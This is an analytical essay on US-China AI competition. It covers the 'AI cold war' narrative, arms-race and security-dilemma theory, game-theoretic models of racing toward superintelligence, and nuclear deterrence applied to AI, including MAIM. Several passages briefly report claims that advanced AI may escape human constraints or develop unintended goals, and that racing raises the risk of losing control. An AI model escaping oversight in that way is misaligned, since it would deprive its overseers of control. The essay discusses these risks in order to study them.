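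An article from the Lowy Institute similarly argues that Chinese laboratories could probably build superintelligence soon after a rival did, as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building the bomb, unless the first one immediately gave its owner a decisive advantage. Chinese laboratories are already trying to automate research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Nobody yet knows whether one country would automate research far enough ahead of the other to make its lead permanent.

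Even a lasting lead would justify a race only if coming second were worse than the risks of racing. Amadori and colleagues point out that the winner could dominate only if it could control a superintelligence. If it could not, both countries would lose. In Zhang Yong's interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, cited a 20% estimate of the risk of disaster, which he attributed to pioneers of the field. He noted that aviation and medicine accept risks far below 1%. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than a measured frequency, but a leader who believed it would have reason to stop racing even without trusting the other side's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence.

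### The "AI Cold War" as a belief

Leaders may act on the argument for a race even if its premises are weak. Presenting AI as a threat to national security, which scholars call securitisation, makes exceptional measures easier to justify. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and other literature, Heeks and He (2024) trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, who reported that talk of a new arms race over AI had filled the American media by that summer. Few academic sources used it, with 12 on Google Scholar in 2019 and 24 in 2023. The phrase appeared a year after China's AI plan and a few months after the first tariffs of the trade war, so relations were already deteriorating when writers began using it.

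Writers who accept the phrase point to the Chinese and American militaries. The Chinese military was preparing for what it called "intelligentized warfare", and in 2023 the Pentagon published a strategy for using AI to gain "decisive superiority on the battlefield". Heeks and He sort the objections into three groups. Critics argue that Americans exaggerate China's abilities, that people who promote the idea benefit from it, and that the idea is dangerous.

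The critics' charge of exaggeration has become less convincing. One critic pointed out that the United States had produced 61 notable models to China's 15, but by 2025 the count was 50 to 30. The critics' historical evidence is stronger. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and neither existed.

Critics who ask who benefits from the claim say American technology companies want weaker regulation and more public money. In China, according to the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, businesses and the public. These motives explain why people repeat the claim, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Some of the critics in the review accept that the fear is sincere and partly justified.

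The danger is that the belief could become self-fulfilling. Zeng argues that China's alarm over AI comes partly from America's and that the two reinforce each other. The sequence of events gives this some support. China's 2017 AI plan alarmed Washington, and Washington's limits on chip sales gave Beijing a further reason to develop its own chips. But two years before the AI plan, China had announced Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that aimed to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. American policy probably sped up this effort rather than starting it.

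### Who promotes the story of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than most of the critics in that review. He examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and hopes to use it to gain lasting dominance, and concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He does not deny that the two countries compete in AI more generally.

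Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was close, and that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government wanted existing industries to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, the companies racing to AGI were American and were mostly racing each other.

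The Transformer article, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, updates the evidence to 2026. AI+, China's main programme for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. It has not brought the country's compute under central control, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme, but one that rivalled the American companies would need enormous amounts of electricity and chips, which are hard to hide.

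Several promoters of the race stood to benefit from it. Shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read 2024 essay about the race with China and then started an investment fund that buys shares in energy and chip companies. The fund is now worth more than $1.5 billion.

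Companies with opposite interests both appeal to the aim of beating China. Anthropic wants stricter limits on chip sales so that America can stay ahead, whereas Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The aim therefore gives officials little help in choosing between policies. Transformer's own connections are also relevant, because its main funder, as the article discloses, also supported research groups that appear to have influenced Joe Biden's policy towards China.

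### The China threat as an argument against regulation

According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry has used the idea of an arms race with China to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

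*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. A recurring theme was what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies build technology that promotes the country's values and interests. The head of one AI company warned senators against a Chinese, state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried about how to promote AI that strengthened democracy, since China wanted its systems to reinforce Communist Party values. Leach shows that company representatives and senators used similar language, but her method cannot show that the companies persuaded the senators, who may already have distrusted China.

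Abiri calls the resulting policy, in which a government gives up safety rules to gain speed, the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law. Abiri finds a more limited version in China, where the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI in 2023 but kept strict controls on political content. Because the Chinese government's internal debates are secret, he has to infer its motives from public statements and changes to the rules.

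### Chinese ambition and alarm

Chinese sources also describe AI as a contest between states. The computer scientist Gao Wen, whom Abiri quotes, called it a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay on how AI is changing global politics, Zhou Li writes that all the major countries see AI as essential to leading future development. Several Chinese companies have adopted the same goal as their American rivals. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, has made AGI the company's main objective. This is good evidence that private companies are ambitious, but it does not prove that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence.

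In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. China's official AI safety framework of September 2026 also names loss of control as a risk.

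Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that influential Chinese advisers did not expect AGI soon. The essay weakens that part of their account, because a leading party journal now treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. But it supports their claim that China wants to cooperate on safety, since it calls for international governance and does not urge China to reach superintelligence first. It also does not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Scholars study securitisation, but the rivals also accuse each other of it. Qing Yuan, for example, accuses unnamed countries of exaggerating AI's importance to security and using export controls to split the industry.

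American concern about Chinese AI does not depend on a race to superintelligence. Heeks and He cite FBI warnings about Chinese hacking and spying with AI, which require only models good enough for those tasks. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about superintelligence, each government has reason to worry about what the other's armed forces and intelligence services could do with the AI they already have.

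## Arms races, technology races and the security dilemma

Two governments that fear each other's military AI may respond by buying weapons faster, trying to reach some technical goal first, or taking precautions that the other side finds threatening. Writers tend to call all three responses an "AI arms race", although their risks differ.

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military power unusually fast in response to one another, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. An arms race has no set end and can continue for as long as the rivals are willing to pay for it. In a technology race, states compete to be the first to reach a technical goal, whether or not it is military. The American and Soviet race to put people on the Moon ended when the United States did so in 1969.

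A state can race to develop a technology even when its rival is making little effort to develop it. The United States built the first atomic bombs largely because it feared that Germany would build them first. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The project also sped up the Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies stole its secrets.

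A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so that both end up worse off. It can arise without a technical goal or unusual spending, even between states that want only to be left alone. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less safe is not harmful in itself, because it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes when the rival reacts, for example by arming until the old balance returns at a higher cost to both.

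### Scharre's test and current budgets

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition over AI was not an arms race. He used a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under this definition, an arms race involves two states of roughly comparable strength, with closely connected foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes reaching 20–25%.

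Scharre accepted that the United States and China might meet the other conditions, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the defence budget at about 1%. He called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the military that learns to use the technology best will win.

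These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Wallace's test measures how fast total military spending grows, and a technology can take a small share of a budget that is growing very fast. Software also costs much less than ships and aircraft, so 1% of the spending could produce more than 1% of the change in fighting power.

American military spending grew at a nearly normal rate from about $850 billion in 2025 to $901 billion in 2026, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026). Then, in April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the increase at 42%, from a higher 2026 total than The Star's. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and develops drones and had received $225.9 million the year before.

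Much of that 240-fold jump looks like a change in accounting, because Task & Purpose reports that the new sum combines all the department's unmanned programmes. A better measure is the total for drones and defences against them. It was more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov, and about 5% of the whole request. Most of the autonomous warfare group's money depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026)).

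Drones are also a poor proxy for AI because people still steer many of them remotely. The request lists AI and data infrastructure among the president's priorities, along with missile defence and the arms industry, but DefenseScoop (2026) gives no separate funding figure for AI and data infrastructure.

China's figures are less detailed. Its official defence budget rose by 7% in 2026 to 1.91 trillion yuan, about $277 billion, after three years of 7.2% growth (Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026)). The budget gives no figure for AI. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have instead studied thousands of procurement notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 (CSET's *The AI race* (2026)). The notices are good evidence of what the armed forces want to buy, but not of how much they spend.

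By Wallace's test, American growth of 42% would be abnormal but Chinese growth of 7% is not, so only the United States would be arming at the pace of an arms race. China spends more than it announces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated its 2025 spending at $335.5 billion, 36% above the official budget, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. But a constant percentage gap would not change the growth rate, so China would have to be hiding a larger share of its spending each year to meet the test.

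The abnormal growth is in private investment. Amazon, Google and Meta together invested $257 billion in a single year, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. That is slightly more than China's official defence budget for 2025. This spending fits a technology race better than an arms race, but even a technology race needs a goal that the competitors share. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* asks how anyone would measure who is ahead. If American companies are trying to build superintelligence while the Chinese government mainly wants AI in its factories, each could reach its own goal first.

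### Arms races and war

Whether the competition over AI counts as an arms race matters because researchers can study how past arms races ended. Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with three (4%) of the other 71.

Critics replied that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of states, which made the link between arms races and war look much stronger. Paul Diehl counted the cases again in 1983 using different rules. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war, and that most of the wars had not followed such a build-up.

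Neither count can establish that the weapons caused the wars. States with a serious quarrel are more likely both to arm and to fight, so the quarrel alone may explain both. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this problem in 2005 by comparing rivals with other rivals. They found that those in an arms race were more likely to have military disputes and wars. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites their study as evidence that arms races can cause conflict.

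The existing rivalry therefore makes a build-up between the United States and China more worrying than one between the United States and Britain. But the historical record is a poor guide to how two nuclear powers will behave. Most of the wars in these studies happened before 1945, and the largest arms race since then, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a direct war. The studies also counted soldiers, ships and money, which don't measure software well.

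### Jervis's two conditions

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition over military AI much better than "arms race". In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis identified two conditions that make such a dilemma severe. The first is that attack has the advantage over defence, so a state that waits may lose, and each side must answer an increase in the other's forces with a larger one. The second is that defensive steps look the same as offensive ones, so a state that wants only protection cannot show it. If both conditions hold, even two peaceful states have reason to arm heavily and to strike first in a crisis. If neither holds, each can limit itself to plainly defensive weapons.

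Whether AI favours attack seems to depend on the kind of war. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine used explosive drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. On land, he thinks drones have helped to stop the front line from moving, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. Most of these drones do not choose their own targets, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

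For the United States and China, the most important question is whether AI could make nuclear retaliation impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, describes fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Nobody can settle this yet, but a government that merely believed its weapons were vulnerable might be quicker to use them.

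AI much more clearly meets the condition that a rival cannot easily tell defence from attack. A missile shield protects cities, but it would also help a state that struck first to survive the weakened retaliation. AI models that find software flaws are similarly ambiguous, because the flaws can be either fixed or exploited. Katzke and Futerman consider the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI nearly impossible to tell apart, and expect both sectors to use it widely.

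Software is also hard to count. A government can compare numbers of aircraft or tanks and decide against a war it would probably lose. As Scharre points out, two states with swarms of drones may have no way to find out whose algorithm is better except by fighting, and both might expect to win.

Frightened governments can also misread the evidence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a system called VRYAN, which estimated the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. Scharre says that KGB officers earned credit for sending reports and that much of what they sent was worthless.

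In Jervis's scheme, the security dilemma is worst when offensive weapons cannot be told apart from defensive ones and offence has the advantage. AI meets the first condition almost everywhere but the second only in some kinds of war. The dilemma is therefore real but not as severe as it could be, because two states that cannot read each other's intentions may still both be safe if defence has the advantage.

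Scharre describes the danger of a competition in speed. American warships have long had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for people to respond. If one state acted faster by automating more of its decisions, its rivals might feel forced to do the same, even if they trusted the machines less than their own officers. No state would gain an advantage, and all would have less control over how a war spread or ended. Stock exchanges had a similar problem when trading programs caused sudden crashes. Regulators made the exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can do this for states at war.

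Rushed development can also make weapons less reliable. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than from a rival trying to build the aircraft first.

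Wars elsewhere add to the pressure because they let all armed forces see which new weapons work. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars probably speed up military competition in AI. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They think that whether faster competition makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack.

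### A game between two states

Deciding whether to race to superintelligence is harder than deciding how many drones to buy. Suppose two states must each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other faces the same figures.

| This state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
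| Race | 5, 3 or 1 | 2 |

The value of racing alone, *T*, decides what kind of game this is. Let *q* be the probability that the other state restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth *Tq* + 2(1 − *q*). Restraint is the better choice when

*q* > 2 / (6 − *T*).

| Value of racing alone (*T*) | When restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never |
| 3 | If the other restrains with probability above 2/3 |
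| 1 | If the other restrains with probability above 2/5 |

With *T* at 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 by holding back. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise. With *T* at 3 or 1, neither state gains by racing alone, so an agreement not to race can hold. But it is also stable for both to race, because a state that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 2. This is a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma, in which each state races only if it expects the other to.

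Danger from the technology itself lowers the value to a state of racing while its rival holds back. Suppose that winning is worth 5 to the state if it keeps control of its AI and −5 if it does not. A 20% chance of losing control lowers the average value of winning to 3, and a 40% chance lowers it to 1. Only the extra danger that comes from hurry reduces the temptation to race. If careful development were just as dangerous, the value of mutual restraint would fall as well, and the temptation would remain.

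An uncontrolled AI would also harm a state whose rival races, so the payoffs of 2 and 0 should fall too. If both fall by the same amount, the probabilities in the table don't change, because the choice depends on the difference between the two payoffs. The example can therefore leave the payoffs at 2 and 0, even though this makes racing alone (1) look worse than racing together (2).

### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

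Supporters of racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the website LessWrong, summarises and rejects their argument that if one side does not build AGI, somebody else will, possibly China, and that this would be worse.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when this argument holds. In their model, published by the American research organisation RAND, being first to AGI is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. A careful state whose rival hurries still has a probability *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either state hurries, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

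(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a state gains by hurrying when its rival does not, before subtracting the danger. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is a quarter, the gain is 2. A danger of 1 gives the prisoner's dilemma above, while dangers of 3 and 5 give the two coordination games, with the same probabilities of 2/3 and 2/5.

The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both governments judge the danger the same way. In a second version, the states choose again each round until AGI arrives, without knowing how many rounds there will be. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. Each state can also threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the agreement, but the threat works only if it can detect a breach. *Equilibrium Strategies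 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, likewise finds that growing risks from the technology could make cooperation possible.

Despite its title, the RAND paper is weak support for the view that states are trapped. Whether the dilemma exists depends on *A*, *B* and *c*, and the paper estimates none of them. *B*, the value of coming second, is especially uncertain. If a follower can copy the leader cheaply within months, *B* is close to *A*, the gain from hurrying nearly disappears, and even a modest danger makes restraint stable. Abraham and her co-authors list an advantage for the second mover among the possibilities they left out.

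Katzke and Futerman's "Manhattan Trap" tries to refute the case for racing to superintelligence from its own premises. They grant that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. On these premises, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was complete. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not pose this danger, but it would not be racing either. The leader could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. A rival that expected to win might hold off, but it would then be too close behind for the leader to spend time on safety.

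The same premises make the winner more likely to lose control of its superintelligence. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, and that speed would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the winner did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country as well as others, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

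Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would much rather restrain than race, but lack the trust to do so. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0. (Their payoff table matches their text only if the column player's figure comes first.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state if the probability that the other restrains is above 1/9. Even imperfect inspection could give a state that much confidence.

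But they also describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. Building is then the smaller risk. The two examples differ mainly in how much each side trusts the other, and the argument alone cannot change how much the United States and China trust each other.

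A more serious difficulty is that leaders have to accept all the premises. A leader who expected a decisive advantage but thought control was easy would still put the value of racing alone near 5. The concentration of power is also mainly a danger to citizens, and a ruler who expected to hold that power could count it as a benefit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control over AI would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. In its model, a state that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins creates no such risk. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale.

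For two evenly matched states, a pause is the best reply to a rival's pause when

*C* ≥ ½ · *W* / (1 − *s*) · (1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *s* is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1), *C* has to be at least about 1.6. A corresponding formula for a state whose rival is racing gives about 8.9.

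By this calculation, both states race if they consider human extinction less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Above 8.9 times, each state should pause whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from hurrying when the result depends more on luck.

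If one state is clearly ahead, the model has another possible outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". For example, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway. The rival should race even if the leader pauses, since hurrying is its only good chance of winning. An American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

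The word "pause" is misleading here, because two states that pause in the model still develop superintelligence, and one of them wins without anything going wrong. A real moratorium might produce no winner, and no government could be sure that caution had removed all the danger. If a pause removed only part of the danger, it would be less attractive, and the limits for *C* would be higher. The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain.

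*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that governments increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden that made AI developers share the results of safety tests. But the paper also notes that Trump revoked the order as one of his first acts in office. Public concern may be growing without persuading the governments that would have to agree to a moratorium.

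**The "triple risk" argument.** In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar case without a formal model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers for a country that races: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They argue that the possible loss is too great to ignore, even for someone who thinks the fear is probably unfounded, so their case does not assume that superintelligence is certain or that it would escape control.

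They are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to start.

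Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country well ahead in AI could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and still care enough about safety to use its lead that way. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

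Aschenbrenner's claim still has some merit. A government with no lead cannot slow down without being overtaken, so a lead is useful to one that wants to be careful. The disagreement is over whether a government that had raced to gain a lead would then give it up.

Rendall and his co-authors recommend that countries share research on keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such research would make any race less deadly, but in the two-state game it would also raise the value of racing alone, because hurrying would add less danger. If that value rose above 4, the problem of trust would become a prisoner's dilemma again, and states would race more readily because racing was safer.

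## Deterrence and agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a security dilemma for four decades without fighting each other openly. The usual explanation is nuclear deterrence, in which each side expected to lose more than it would gain by attacking. From the 1960s they also signed agreements that made an accidental war less likely. The United States and China have nuclear weapons too, so they already deter each other. AI could weaken that deterrence, and some strategists hope to extend it to AI development.

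### How nuclear deterrence works

Suppose a state is considering a surprise nuclear attack. It gains *G* if the victim cannot hit back and loses *L* if the victim does. If *P* is the probability of retaliation, the attack is a bad bet when *PL* > (1 − *P*)*G*, or

*P* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Few gains could make up for the loss of a country's main cities. If the loss *L* is 99 times the gain *G*, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. This helps explain American caution over Cuba in 1962. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but no general could promise President Kennedy that a first strike would destroy all the Soviet missiles that could reach American cities.

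Retaliation is likely only if some of the victim's weapons survive the attack. From 1960 the United States kept missile submarines at sea, where the Soviet Union could not reliably find them, and the Soviet Union later did the same.

The attacker also has to know that the weapons would survive, so a state that relies on deterrence has some reason to let its rival see what it has. Spy satellites gave rivals much of this information about missiles, whether or not the state that owned them wanted it known.

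Finally, the threat to retaliate must be credible. A state whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so a rational government might not retaliate. But no attacker could count on that, and the Soviet Union made retaliation more certain with a system called the "dead hand", which could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. The system probably reassured Soviet generals more than it frightened American ones, because Moscow kept it secret.

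### AI compared with the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that software is hard to detect. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but it gives less support to any particular proposal. Hatz chose works that draw on the nuclear case, so their number doesn't show that the lessons hold.

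AI only partly meets the condition of survival. A trained model is a file, and a state can keep copies of it in many places. But running the most capable models for many users takes large buildings full of chips, which stay in one place and draw as much electricity as a town. An attack could therefore leave a state with its models intact but few chips to run them on.

A bigger problem for deterrence is that demonstrating a new way into a rival's networks shows the rival what to repair, whereas displaying a missile in a parade doesn't make it less useful. Hidden attacks add to the uncertainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems had already been compromised.

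A threat to retaliate with AI is not very frightening either. Cyberattacks can do great damage, but their effects are hard to predict and the victim can usually recover. The victim also has to work out who was responsible. This is harder than with a ballistic missile, which radar and satellites can trace to its launch site, because hackers can work through computers in other countries. Both *L* and *P* in the formula above would be smaller.

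States can protect their AI with older weapons. Hatz cites a 2022 paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The United States would not need a superintelligent weapon to deter China from bombing a data centre in Texas. This deterrence would depend on conventional and nuclear forces, so it would last only as long as AI did not make those forces useless.

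### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. He also points out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

Both reasons seem sound. Hiding weapons often costs less than finding them, and a decoy launcher costs far less than the sensor network needed to tell it from a real one. A state that doubted its submarines could stay hidden could build more warheads or spread them more widely. As for production, even a perfect design for a missile shield protects nobody until factories have made thousands of interceptors and crews have learned to use them. A rival would probably notice this work, and would have months or years to respond.

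A first strike must also succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, which was still enough to deter in the example above, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99% against each launcher, without being able to rehearse against the real targets.

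This arithmetic assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently of the others. A hidden intrusion into the system that sends launch orders could disable all 100 at once, so it threatens deterrence more than a better way of tracking submarines does. States have some protection against this. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack wipes out the government, and they can open it without a working network.

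China has more reason to worry than the United States because it has several hundred warheads, while the United States has several thousand. Rendall and his co-authors fear that a weaker state that was falling behind might let a machine make launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent. Deterrence could then survive in Fearon's sense while an accidental war became more likely.

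### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, tries to apply deterrence to the building of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump two months earlier that America must win the "AI War". The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after "mutual assured destruction", the condition in which each superpower could destroy the other no matter who struck first.

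Like Katzke and Futerman, they assume that a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The threatened state would sabotage the project before it was finished, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack. Every government can foresee this, so none should bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the current situation. They want governments to make that situation more stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and allowing enough inspection for rivals to see that nobody is making a bid for dominance. As Hatz notes, MAIM is only one part of their strategy. The other two are to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

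Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND replied that month in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They doubt the comparison with mutual assured destruction, under which a state promised to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, over an AI project that its rival might not finish. Attacking a nuclear power in this way could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

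The history of preventive attacks supports these doubts. The United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear programme before 1949, while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. American officials discussed an attack on China's programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials did so in 1969, but neither country attacked. Israel did destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iraq then put more money into a secret nuclear programme.

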